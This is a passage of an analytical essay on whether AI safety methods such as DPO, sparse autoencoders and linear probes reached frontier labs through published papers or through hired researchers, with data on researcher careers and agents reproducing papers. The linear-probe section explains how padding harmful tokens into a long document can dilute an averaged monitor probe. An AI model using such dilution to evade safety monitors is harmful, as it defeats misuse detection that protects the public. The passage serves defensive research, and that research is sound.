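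Other surveys had similar results. The National Academies' *Furthering America's Research Enterprise* (2014) calls the agreement with an earlier survey by Levin and colleagues striking. Drug companies relied unusually heavily on university biology and on patents and licences, but even they ranked papers and conferences higher than patents and licences.

Informal contact, conferences and consulting all involve people talking to each other, so companies' need for papers doesn't mean they can do without people. The managers valued talking with academics quite highly, but they didn't think that employing recent graduates was the main way to do it.

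Hiring could also score badly in such a survey while mattering a great deal to a few companies, because thousands of companies can read a paper but very few can employ its author. If a channel transforms five laboratories in a hundred and does nothing for the rest, most managers will rate it as unimportant. The category covered recent graduates, so the ranking is weak evidence about senior professors who move to a company.

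A study by the US National Science Foundation and the Census Bureau found that innovative companies most often got new technology by hiring skilled employees, buying equipment and using consultants, according to the National Academies. These results seem to contradict the Carnegie Mellon results, but the study covered technology from any source. Hiring an engineer from a competitor would count, even if the engineer had never worked in a university.

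In *Analysing preferences for knowledge transfer channels between universities and industry*, Bekkers and Bodas Freitas (2008), researchers in the Netherlands, asked people in universities and companies about 23 channels. They found that the two groups hardly differed in how important they thought each channel was. The industry a company belonged to didn't explain much either. The academic discipline, the kind of knowledge involved, and the characteristics of the researchers and their workplaces were better predictors.

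All these studies rely on what people say is important. Carioli, Czarnitzki and Rammer (2024), in *Industry-Science-Interaction in Innovation*, instead looked at what companies earned from new products. They used a German survey of 8,000 to 9,000 companies a year to compare companies that began working with universities to similar ones that didn't. They examined joint research, research services (such as consulting), licensing, and what they call human resource transfer.

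In the German study, only joint research increased sales of new products, and only when the government had subsidised it. The study's "human resource transfer" category means students writing theses at a company, temporary staff exchanges, and employees training at a university. These are closer to Ethan Perez's internship at DeepMind than to his later job at Anthropic, so the result doesn't show that hiring researchers is ineffective. Joint research also involves a lot of personal contact, since people from both sides work on the same problem and can change direction together when something fails. Sales of new products are also a poor measure of safety methods, because a filter that stops a model from helping a criminal may not generate any sales.

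Studies that trace knowledge transfer through documents tend to miss the kinds that leave none. Roach and Cohen (2012), in *Lens or Prism?*, matched the 1994 survey answers to the patents of 676 laboratories. Laboratories that relied more on consulting, contract research and joint projects used more public research, according to their managers, but their patents didn't cite significantly more of it. Citations understated even the use of papers. A one-standard-deviation increase in reliance on papers, conferences and informal contact was associated with a 183 percent increase in the share of projects using public research, but only a 17 percent increase in citations to papers and similar documents. AI labs' papers and system cards probably have the same bias, since they rarely mention informal conversations between engineers and professors.

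### What written accounts leave out

In the early 1970s, the British sociologist Harry Collins visited laboratories in Britain that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a new kind of carbon dioxide laser built by scientists in Canada. He reported in 1974 that nobody had got the laser working from written accounts alone. The successful teams had been in touch with someone who had already built one, and talking to a person who merely knew about the laser wasn't enough. The length of an electrical lead turned out to matter, and some builders got it right by copying a working laser, without knowing that the length was important.

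*Tacit Knowledge and University-Industry Technology Transfer* (Lee, 2019) distinguishes tacit knowledge that may be impossible to put into words from knowledge that someone could write down but hasn't. Much tacit knowledge is of the second kind, including the length of the lead. Once somebody noticed that the length mattered, it could go into a paper, and the next laboratory would have one less reason to visit. Lee argues that inventors usually have to deal with users in person to pass on what a patent leaves out. They can do this by consulting, doing research that a company sponsors, or taking a job there.

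Collins's evidence about how people learned to build the laser is persuasive, but it comes from a few laboratories and one unreliable type of machine. Lynne Zucker and Michael Darby of the University of California, Los Angeles, studied a whole industry. They identified the most productive scientists in the early years of genetic engineering and found that where and when these "stars" published was a good predictor of where and when companies began to use biotechnology. They also counted the papers that stars wrote with a company's own scientists. In 1996 they reported that, for an average company, five such papers were associated with about five more products in development, 3.5 more on the market and 860 more employees.

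The best companies may have attracted the best scientists, so we can't attribute these numbers entirely to working with a star. Scientists can also write papers with a company's scientists without leaving their university. But Zucker and Darby plausibly argued that the stars were so valuable because few people knew the new techniques, and those who did tended to guard them. They estimated that this extraordinary value lasted for 10 to 15 years after the founding discovery of 1973.

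Studies of "learning by hiring" examine what happens to a company's inventions after new researchers arrive. In *Experience matters*, Kaiser, Kongsted and colleagues (2018) used patents and employment records to follow research staff between employers, focusing on people with university research experience. These people contributed most when they had also worked in a technology company, or when their new employer had a scientist among its top managers. A former academic may therefore have trouble getting research used at a company where nobody understands it.

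Personal contact ranks higher in some surveys than the 1994 ranking might suggest. SSTI summarises one in which licensing executives said that contacts between their research staff and university staff were the most important source of university technologies. An OECD review, *Organizational behavior and human resources management for public to private knowledge transfer*, similarly concludes that industry most values the channels with the closest relationships. Licensing executives aren't typical, since they deal with inventions that a company has already decided to pursue, and by then somebody has probably read the paper.

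### How a paper leads to a job

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, provide the best evidence on computer scientists. They traced the careers of about 150,000 people by matching researchers who had published at any of 89 conferences to online professional profiles. They then looked at who joined six large technology companies: Alphabet (which owns Google), Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM.

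Of those who finished a doctorate in 2005, about 5 percent were at one of the six companies three years later, and 26 percent were in tenure-track university posts. For those who finished in 2020, the figures were 11 and 15 percent. Academics who published an AI paper in a given year were 0.8 percentage points more likely to be at one of the six the next year, which more than doubled their chances. New PhDs with AI papers were less likely to get a tenure-track post, while those with papers in other areas of computer science were more likely to get an academic job.

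This doesn't prove that the papers got anyone hired. People who want to work at Google may choose to write the sort of paper Google likes. To address this, Miserocchi and colleagues used data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes all its submissions, including those it rejects, with the referees' scores. Luck plays a large part in which papers get accepted. When the NeurIPS conference had some papers judged twice in 2014, the second set of reviewers rejected 60 percent of those the first had accepted.

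The sample was about 18,000 people who submitted to ICLR for the first time between 2017 and 2020. For the main comparison, Miserocchi and colleagues left out anyone already working at one of the six companies the year before. A simple comparison of the remaining accepted and rejected authors would still have been unfair, because the accepted papers were better. Their most common referee score averaged 6.31 out of 10, against 4.00 for the rejected papers. So the researchers gave each rejected author a weight of

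$$w=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability that a paper like theirs, by an author like them, would be accepted. A rejected author with a 75 percent chance counts as three people, while one with a 20 percent chance counts as a quarter of a person. The estimates of $p$ were chosen to make the two groups match exactly, on average, in their most common and lowest scores, education, earlier publications and job history.

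Acceptance raised the probability of working at one of the six companies by 2.9 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, whose chances were 9.4 points higher after three years, and was about 2 points for people already in academic jobs. Accepted authors were no more likely than rejected authors to list a full-time job, which suggests that the effect doesn't come from accepted authors being keener to update their profiles. After the weighting, accepted papers still scored 0.38 points higher on average, and this small difference in quality could explain some of the effect, though probably not most of it.

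ICLR puts rejected papers online too, so companies could have read them. If companies had only wanted the methods, acceptance would have mattered much less. They more likely treated acceptance as a sign that the author would do good work later. The study is therefore strong evidence that papers help companies find people, but weak evidence that companies hire people to get the method in a particular paper.

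Meeting people at the conference also seems to help. Companies pay between $5,000 and $100,000 to sponsor ICLR, which gets them a stand and a chance to recruit. Students and postdocs with an accepted paper were about 1 percentage point more likely to join one of the smaller sponsors within a year. There was no such increase for companies that sponsored the conference the year before or after.

An accepted paper can also help keep someone in a university. Among students and postdocs, women with an accepted paper were about 7 percentage points more likely to be in a tenure-track post one to two years later, but acceptance had no lasting effect on their chances of working at one of the six companies. For men, acceptance raised the chances of working at one of those companies but had no lasting effect on their chances of being in a tenure-track post. Miserocchi and colleagues suggest that universities'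 efforts to hire more women may partly explain the difference.

### Why papers and hires are hard to separate

Walsh had noticed a similar pattern in the 1994 answers, where managers who rated one channel as important tended to rate the others as important too. He explained that someone at a company might read an article and then arrange an informal meeting with its academic author. At ICLR, the company may then offer the author a job.

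People trained in research also find papers easier to use. *The Influence of University Research on Industrial Innovation* found that companies that employ inventors with university research experience are more likely to cite university patents. Roach and Cohen found that laboratories with a larger share of PhDs and medical doctors used more public research. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 16.9 percent more use as reported by managers, and with 39.4 percent more citations to papers and similar documents. The gap suggests that people with doctorates also cite more out of habit, which may explain some of the difference in university patent citations too.

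Economists call two things complements if having one makes the other more valuable. For a company that wants to use a method, a paper and a hire are complements if

$$V(\text{both})-V(\text{paper only})>V(\text{hire only})-V(\text{neither})$$

where $V$ is what the company gains. Suppose a company would gain 10 from the paper alone, 10 from hiring the inventor alone, and 30 from both. Adding the hire is worth 20 if the company already has the paper, but only 10 if it doesn't.

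The benefit in this example can't be divided into a share from the hire and a share from the paper. The company would lose 20 of its 30 without the hire and also 20 without the paper, and those losses add up to 40, which is more than the whole benefit. We can still ask whether the company would have managed without the hire, and the answer can differ for each method.

Christoph Grimpe and Katrin Hussinger tested whether formal and informal transfer reinforce each other among more than 2,000 German manufacturing companies. Formal transfer involves a contract for a patent or joint research, while informal transfer happens through personal contacts. Companies that used both did better at innovation, and the two did reinforce each other. But the same companies often used both, with a correlation of 0.74, which makes it hard to estimate the effect of either separately. Neither category is quite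 the same as reading a paper or hiring its author, so the result supports the argument about papers and hires only by analogy.

### How far this applies to AI labs

The 1994 survey recorded the opinions of managers in industries such as steel, cars and glass, where projects rarely began with research. According to INFORMS, 90 percent of respondents named customers as a source of new projects, and 74 percent named their own manufacturing operations. Frontier labs are very different from these companies, but the Dutch study found that the kind of knowledge mattered more than the industry. A useful question, then, is whether a safety method is more like a recipe or Collins's laser.

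Researchers can now release their code along with a paper, and someone who runs the code copies every setting, including ones whose importance the author never noticed. British physicists building a laser had to visit a working one to get the length of an electrical lead right, but an engineer can get the equivalent detail by downloading a program. That should make papers more useful than they were in 1994 and reduce the time for which an inventor's knowledge stays scarce. It's hard to imagine that only a few experts would know how to use a published safety method for 10 to 15 years, as happened with genetic engineering. But a lab that releases several models a year might still pay a lot to have a method six months sooner.

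The older studies also assume that research happens in universities and that companies receive it, which is only partly true in AI. Miserocchi and colleagues report that industry researchers now contribute to more than 45 percent of papers at academic AI conferences. A method can also have mixed origins. Academics had tried learning from human preferences on small problems before OpenAI and DeepMind researchers scaled it up. An academic who joins such a company may learn more about the latest methods than they bring. Some of what looks like transfer from a university is therefore just researchers moving to where the work in their field happens.

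Labs also hold models that outsiders can't study in full. In Collins's case, the laser's inventors also had a working one, and everybody else came to see it. With safety methods, the academic often has the method but the lab has the model. Roger Grosse couldn't have explained in his earlier papers how well influence functions would work on a very large language model, because nobody knew until he and his colleagues tried them at Anthropic.

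The older surveys hardly covered this reason for hiring, which has more to do with access than with what an inventor knows. If access is what matters, a lab could also give it to a professor who stays at a university and consults. Consulting ranked above hiring in 1994. But a consultant can do this kind of work only if the lab lets them see inside the model, and even Anthropic's outside testers now have to work with its blocking filters on.

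Miserocchi and colleagues' data come closest to covering the frontier labs. Their six companies include the owners of two, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Their career records end in 2023, and most of the AI papers they cover came before the rise of large language models. The records show where people went to work, but not whether they used their old methods there.

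## Did safety methods reach the labs through hires or through papers?

Comparing dates can rule out some explanations that career records alone can't. If a lab was using a method before any of the method's inventors worked there, it can't have got the method by hiring them.

### Two dates and a list of authors

The test for each method is to find the first academic publication that describes it and the first documented use by a frontier lab, then check whether any of the publication's authors was at that lab by the date of that use.

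A method counts as arriving by paper alone if none of its authors worked at the lab and the lab bought nothing from them. It counts as arriving by person if an inventor on the lab's staff supplied it before anyone had published it, and by supplier if the lab paid an outside company to apply it. Every other case counts as mixed, including when the method was already published and one of its authors worked at the lab.

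This test is crude because it ignores conversations at conferences and new employees who shared an office with an author for four years. "Paper alone" therefore means only that the lab used the method without employing any of its inventors.

### Direct preference optimisation

By 2023, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) worked well but was cumbersome, because developers had to train two models and keep generating new replies during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), written by six researchers at Stanford, showed that developers could skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning.

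Their derivation starts from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to earn a high reward without drifting too far from a reference model, normally a copy of the language model from before this stage of training. Let $\pi(y|x)$ be the probability that the model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ the same probability for the reference model, $r(x,y)$ the reward, and $\beta$ the penalty for drifting. Earlier researchers had already worked out what the best possible model looks like:

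$$\pi(y|x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\cdot\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The formula multiplies each reply's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Computing $Z(x)$ requires adding up a term for every reply the model could write, so the formula was hard to use directly.

Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to give the reward in terms of the model:

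$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula, which RLHF uses to predict people's choices, depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both replies answer the same prompt, so they share the same $Z(x)$, and it cancels. With $y_w$ for the reply people preferred and $y_l$ for the one they rejected, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

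The loss uses only probabilities that the two models can compute for replies people have already compared. At the start of training the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are 0, the predicted chance of the human choice is 0.5, and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose each reply has 100 tokens, and training raises the probability of every token in the preferred reply by about 5 percent and lowers every token in the rejected one by about as much. These small changes add up over the whole reply, so the logarithms become roughly 5 and −5. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the scaled difference is 1, which gives a predicted chance of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31.

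The gradient also weights each pair, heavily when the model ranks the two replies wrongly and less as it gets them right. In the example, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.27. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weight could make the model degenerate. With the weight, their method did at least as well as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a conversation, using models of up to 6 billion parameters.

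Fourteen months later Meta used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training on human preferences, each including DPO. Meta had also tried PPO, the standard algorithm for RLHF, and found that DPO needed less computing and gave better results, especially at following instructions. There's no sign that any of the six Stanford researchers had joined Meta by then.

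Meta had to change the loss in two places. One change was to leave out special formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a turn. These tokens appear in both the preferred and the rejected reply, so the original loss pushed their probabilities up and down at once. Meta suspected that this was why its models sometimes repeated themselves at the end of a reply or stopped abruptly.

The second change addresses a problem with using only a difference. The loss falls even if the preferred reply becomes half as likely, provided the rejected one becomes a quarter as likely, so training can make the model worse at writing the replies people want. Meta added a small term that rewards the model for keeping the preferred reply probable, similar to one other researchers had published earlier that year.

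These corrections are the sort of knowledge that an inventor might have brought along, except that the inventors had tested nothing larger than 6 billion parameters. Meta learned about the formatting tokens by watching its own models and then put the fix in a paper. (It also kept a reward model after all, to pick the best of 10 to 30 candidate replies when preparing training examples. Meta evidently took the part of the Stanford idea that saved it trouble and left the rest.)

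### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into simpler pieces that people can hope to interpret. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A likely reason is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons. This is possible because only a few features are active at any moment.

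The mathematics behind sparse autoencoders came from neuroscience. In the 1990s Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed that the brain's visual cortex represents each image by activating a few cells from a very large set. Learning such a set from data alone is called sparse dictionary learning. Machine learning researchers later trained networks to do this, and *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) traces sparse autoencoders back to work on images in 2011 and 2014, where the features were things like edges.

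Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the idea to small public language models that September. Their autoencoder takes a list of activations $\mathbf{x}$ and computes

$$\mathbf{c}=\text{ReLU}(M\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=M^{\top}\mathbf{c}$$

Each row of $M$ is one feature, a direction in the space of activations. The list $\mathbf{c}$ holds the strength of each feature, with ReLU setting any negative strength to zero, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the attempt to rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ from the features. Training minimises

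$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\alpha\|\mathbf{c}\|_1$$

where the first term is the error in rebuilding $\mathbf{x}$, and the second adds up the strengths of all the features.

A model's activity at some point might be just two numbers, (3, 4), and a dictionary might have three features, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activity can be rebuilt exactly as 3 of the first feature plus 4 of the second, or as 5 of the third alone. The strengths add up to 7 in the first description and 5 in the second, so the sparsity penalty is lower for the one that uses a single feature. If the model uses the direction (0.6, 0.8) for apostrophes, the autoencoder has found a feature that a person can name.

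Cunningham and colleagues found an apostrophe feature, and removing it mainly lowered the model's prediction that the next token would be "s". To score features in bulk, they had GPT-4 describe each one from sample texts, then had a language model predict from the description where else the feature would be active. The features scored better on average than neurons or the pieces that older statistical methods produce, but the advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared by the last. Some features made no sense. For example, one of the first five in one dictionary, which GPT-4 described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored slightly below zero.

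Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study of a one-layer language model, in October 2023. Cunningham and colleagues' paper had come out only weeks earlier, far too late for Anthropic to have read it before doing the work. Both groups could draw on the same older papers. Cunningham and colleagues also used Anthropic's 2022 research on superposition to explain why the method should work, so ideas had been moving from the lab to outside researchers too.

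The outside group barely counts as academic. Its members listed their affiliations as EleutherAI (a research collective), the MATS mentoring programme, Apollo Research and a small safety centre in Bristol, so a search limited to university departments would miss the group.

Anthropic then hired one of them, Hoagy Cunningham, who was one of 26 co-authors on *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). *Scaling Monosemanticity* extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that customers were using. People had doubted that the method would work on a model of that size. Cunningham may well have helped to resolve that doubt, but Anthropic had shown it could extract features before he joined.

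Anthropic now uses sparse autoencoders in its safety work. *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders*, by Der, Kamath and Thompson, describes the usual procedure. Researchers find a conversation in which a model behaves worryingly, look for the features active in it, such as distress or an awareness of being tested, and watch for those features in other conversations.

### Linear probes

Collin Burns's contrast-consistent search trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, without labels. An ordinary linear probe is simpler. Someone collects examples of, say, harmful and harmless prompts, runs the model on them, and records the list of activations $\mathbf{x}_j$ at each token $j$. Training then finds a single list of weights $\mathbf{w}$, and the probe's score for a prompt with $n$ tokens is

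$$f=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x}_j$$

The probe flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, introduced linear probes in 2016 to find out what each layer of a network had computed. For years, most people used them in a similar way, to study models.

Probes held up well against newer methods. In 2024, Anthropic researchers tried using sparse autoencoder features to detect dangerous questions about biological weapons. They wrote on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's interpretability site, that a probe on the raw activations was a strong baseline and might be the better choice where accuracy mattered most.

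Probes became attractive as monitors because they cost little to run. Checking each conversation with a second language model may double a lab's costs if that model is about as capable as the first. A probe adds almost no cost because it reuses activity that the first model has already computed. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes were about as accurate as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google DeepMind has since deployed probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses.

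The textbook probe wasn't good enough for this because it averages token scores over the whole prompt. If a 100-token prompt has 20 harmful tokens that score 5 each and 80 harmless tokens that score −1 each, the average is (100 − 80)/100 = 0.2, and a probe with a threshold of zero flags the prompt. If an attacker puts the same 20 tokens into a document of 10,000, the average drops to about −0.99 and the request gets through. Training on long documents would help, but it cost more than ten times as much for similar results.

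Kramár and colleagues changed the averaging instead. One of their designs takes a weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average, so harmless padding can't dilute the signal. They also let the probe decide only the clear cases and sent the doubtful ones to a language model. With about 8 percent of prompts going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, though the error bars were wide. These changes did little to stop attackers who keep adapting their prompts.

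Several of the parts they compared or built on came from other people's papers. Probes with several layers appear in a 2024 paper by Andy Zou, a founder of Gray Swan, and colleagues. Another design, which follows a running average along the text, came from Cunningham, who was by then working on monitors at Anthropic. Anthropic had hired him after his work on one method, and he went on to improve a different one. Anthropic gained his skill by hiring him, but a competitor was able to try the improved method because he published it.

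More recent monitors still read activations but no longer use a linear classifier. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) uses a small network that reads the tokens in sequence, trained partly on attacks by an automated red teamer and partly on data from real use. It lists overhead as one obstacle to wider adoption, because checking every token is practical only if engineers build the probe into the software that runs the model. Only people inside a lab could do that work, although an academic could publish the probe formula in 2016.

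### What the dates show

| Method | Academic publication | First documented lab use | Author at that lab by then? | Furthest documented use | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | by 2012 | 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind | no sign of one | training of products | paper alone |
| Direct preference optimisation | May 2023 | July 2024, Meta | no sign of one | training of products | paper alone |
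| Linear probes | 2016 | by 2023, Google DeepMind | no sign of one | monitoring of products | paper alone |
| Sparse autoencoders | 1990s (sparse coding); September 2023 (language models) | October 2023, Anthropic | no; one by May 2024 | safety research on a released model | mixed |
| Influence functions | 2015 (K-FAC); 2017 (deep learning) | 2023, Anthropic | yes | research | mixed |
| Watermarking | none before the lab's prototype | 2022, OpenAI | yes | prototype | person |
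| Purchased red teaming | 2023 | by 2025, Anthropic | no | testing of products | supplier |

The verdict on learning from human preferences is the least satisfactory of the seven. None of the academics who had tried it on small problems seems to have worked on the 2017 paper, so the result is "paper alone". But their earlier papers had been available for years, and it took a team that included Paul Christiano to put them to use. The test counts only people who brought the method itself, so it leaves out anyone who brought a reason to use it.

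Sparse autoencoders are a mixed case for a different reason. In October 2023 Anthropic had the method from older papers and its own staff, and by May 2024 it also employed one of the method's inventors from outside the company. Judged only by the first date, the method would count as arriving through papers alone.

### Three meanings of "main channel"

More of the seven methods reached the labs through papers than through hires. Three came through papers alone, one through a researcher, one through a supplier, and two through a mix of routes. The two mixed methods had also been published, and Gray Swan's founders published their attack on chatbots before they had a company. Watermarking is therefore the only method that no lab could have started from a paper.

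Hires look more important than papers if the main channel is the fastest one. OpenAI had a working watermark within about five months of Aaronson's arrival, before he had published anything about it. Influence functions are stronger evidence, since every lab could read about them from 2017 and nobody had made them work on a large language model. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) cites an Anthropic paper from September 2022 that lists Roger Grosse as a co-author. Less than a year after that paper, Anthropic had applied influence functions to a model with 52 billion parameters. DPO took fourteen months to reach a lab without any of its inventors, which is quick for a paper, and learning from human preferences took at least five years.

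A long delay doesn't always mean that a lab lacked someone who knew the method, though. Probes took about a decade to get from Montreal into Gemini, mainly because for most of that time no lab had a chatbot that criminals wanted to use.

Papers also did better on depth of use. All three methods that reached the labs only through papers were used to shape or guard models that the public uses. Influence functions and OpenAI's watermark were not, even though their inventors worked at the labs. Purchased red teaming was used on released models, but only to find problems that others then had to fix.

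I wouldn't read this as evidence that hiring an inventor holds a method back. The DPO loss fits on one line, and a linear probe is a single list of weights. Simple methods like these are easy to learn from a paper and need little enough compute to run on a product with millions of users, so their simplicity probably explains both columns. Influence functions need elaborate approximations and a pass through the training data, which gives a lab reason to hire Grosse but also makes them hard to justify running every day.

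The answer changes again if one counts each lab separately, because the table records only the first documented use of each method. Anthropic got RLHF largely through hires, but they came from OpenAI, where they had worked on it, rather than from a university. Google's watermark may owe something to Aaronson's public talks. A method can reach its first lab through a hire and later labs through papers, and the share of labs that get it from papers will nearly always rise as more labs adopt it.

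### What the table can't show

All seven methods are well known, and people mostly hear about methods that worked. Some researcher has surely joined a lab with a promising technique, spent months finding out that it fails on large models, and moved on. That would be a transfer by hiring, and a useful one because the lab learned that the technique doesn't work at scale, but researchers rarely publish such failures. The count also leaves out published methods that labs tried and quietly dropped, so it's hard to tell whether the missing cases bias it toward hires or papers.

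Lab secrecy biases the record in a clearer direction, toward papers, because technical reports cite papers, as Meta's did for DPO, but seldom credit a colleague's advice. Secrecy also makes methods appear to have been adopted later than they were. Google DeepMind's researchers had almost certainly used linear probes before 2023, and any lab may have used a method for a year before publishing anything about it.

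"Paper alone" gives a paper too much credit when the lab developed the same method independently. Anthropic and an outside group arrived at sparse autoencoders for language models within weeks of each other. If Anthropic had been six months slower, the publication dates would have suggested that it had copied the outside group. Dates can't show whether a lab got an idea from a paper or had the same idea and looked up the citation afterwards. The evidence that a paper carried the method is stronger for DPO than for most methods, because Meta names the Stanford paper, uses its loss and lists the changes Meta made.

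### AI agents that reproduce papers

Papers can spread a method more effectively if the reader doesn't have to be an expert. AI agents can now read a paper, write the code and run the experiments, and researchers have spent two years measuring how well they do it.

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to reproduce 20 machine learning papers from 2024 without seeing the original code. They graded the attempts against 8,316 requirements drawn up with one of each paper's authors. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 percent. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning scored 41.4 percent after 48 hours of work, counting the best of their three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6 percent. The agents and the people also got a page of clarifications from each paper's authors, because the papers alone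 left too much out.

Scores have risen sharply since. In August 2026 Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, reported 93.0 for its own Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8 for Claude Fable 5. Those figures come from a shorter version of the test, in which a judge reads the agent's code but nobody runs it. On that version, o1 had scored 43.4 less than two years earlier. In 2025 the correlation between the short test and the full one was 0.48, so good marks for code are only a rough sign of success.

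*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) set a harder standard by requiring agents to reproduce one particular number from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers by running an experiment themselves. The best agent succeeded on 41 percent of papers released with code, data and a trained model, and on 27 percent of those released without the trained model. Where there was no code, the best result was 15 percent. The four models tested were not the strongest available, so these are low estimates of what a frontier lab's agents can do. For comparison, human researchers in one determined effort reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the original code.

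The drop from 41 to 15 percent parallels Harry Collins's laser study, since an agent that has only the prose must guess the missing details. However, of the 687 NeurIPS papers whose materials Salunkhe and colleagues could check, 77 percent had released code.

The agents' failed attempts used, on average, only 29 percent of the available computing time. The most common mistake was to write out the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers, whereas the method's inventor would know which number to check first.

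Better instructions and training seem to help with this. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) made an agent list each of a paper's claims as a target and record evidence for it before moving on. *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, a summary of the study, reports that the agent matched all 158 targets in twelve runs, though on only four papers. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) treated filling in the gaps as a skill that a model can learn. They trained a fairly small model to direct a much larger coding agent in recreating hundreds of figures, each from a paper with that figure blacked out. On tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences, which it hadn't trained on, the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 60 percent of the time.

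In the largest public trial, 1,221 people with coding agents examined 2,226 papers from a 2026 machine learning conference over 19 days. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that they fully reproduced 266 papers, about 12 percent, and confirmed at least one claim in 51 percent. Many of the rest were inconclusive because materials were missing or the tests were too small. In *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which covers fields outside machine learning such as chemistry and photonics, the best agent fully reproduced 14 percent of the 93 papers.

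I expect all these numbers to become outdated quickly. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that an older model's score is little help in predicting a newer model's, and gives the example of a set of machine learning competitions on which the best score rose from 17 to 64 percent in sixteen months.

AI agents already make it less necessary to hire a researcher to get their published method running. A lab with good agents and the original code can try a method within days, and can try twenty and keep one. That shortens the time during which few people besides the inventor know how to make the method work. If such agents had existed in 2017, some lab might have tried influence functions on a language model years before Grosse did.

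AI agents help less with knowledge that wasn't in the paper because nobody had it yet. An agent could write the DPO loss from the Stanford paper in minutes, but the trouble with formatting tokens only showed up when Meta trained its own models, and someone had to notice the odd endings and guess the cause. Agents may come to do that too, but for now they seem weaker at judging results than at producing them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 spent six days on each of two open problems that human teams had also tackled. It did the engineering well but was bad at telling when it had adequately solved a problem, and expert reviewers rejected both of its papers.

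Agents that can reproduce a published paper also can't replace researchers whom labs hire for their future work rather than for a method they have already published.

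## What do universities lose in research and teaching?

When a lab hires an academic, the researcher's future work won't happen at a university and may never be published. The labs could lose too, since direct preference optimisation and linear probes both reached them through papers that academics published. Economists have measured part of the loss by tracking AI researchers as they change jobs. None of their large studies separates safety research from other AI research, so the results apply to safety only by analogy.

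### Where AI researchers work and what they earn

Chikis, the Chicago economist Ufuk Akcigit and their colleagues matched researchers' academic papers to the US Census Bureau's employment records, which show where people work and what they earn each quarter. Earlier studies relied mostly on papers, so they could not track anyone who stopped publishing, as many people do after joining a company. The new data cover 2001 to 2021 and include 42,000 people who published mainly on AI or closely related subjects.

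Industry employed 48 percent of these researchers in 2001 and 68 percent in 2019. "Industry" here means any employer outside higher education, including hospitals and banks as well as Google.

| | Universities, early 2000s | Universities, about 2020 | Industry, early 2000s | Industry, about 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in the data | 3,800 | 12,000 | 3,500 | 22,500 |
| Median age | 42 | 42 | 39 | 37 |
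| Share of AI papers | 73% | 68% | 27% | 32% |
| Pay of the top 1 percent, in 2015 dollars | $301,000 | $392,000 | $595,000 | $1.94 million |

Universities weren't running out of AI researchers. They had about three times as many around 2020 as around 2000, and they still produced about two thirds of the papers. Their share fell because companies grew much faster. (Some of the growth at universities was in doctoral students and part-time teachers, so the number of professors probably rose less.)

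The gap in top pay grew from $294,000 to about $1.5 million a year, not counting unexercised stock options. Sanders and Schneier mention a more recent offer, reportedly $250 million over four years from Meta to a single researcher. That is more than 20 times the 2021 figure for the top 1 percent, after adjusting for inflation.

Most researchers who leave are young. In 2021, about 6.6 percent of university AI researchers under 40 moved to industry, compared with 1.1 percent of those aged 40 or over. The younger group's rate was 4.4 percent in 2010. Press reports about departing department chairs therefore describe unusual cases.

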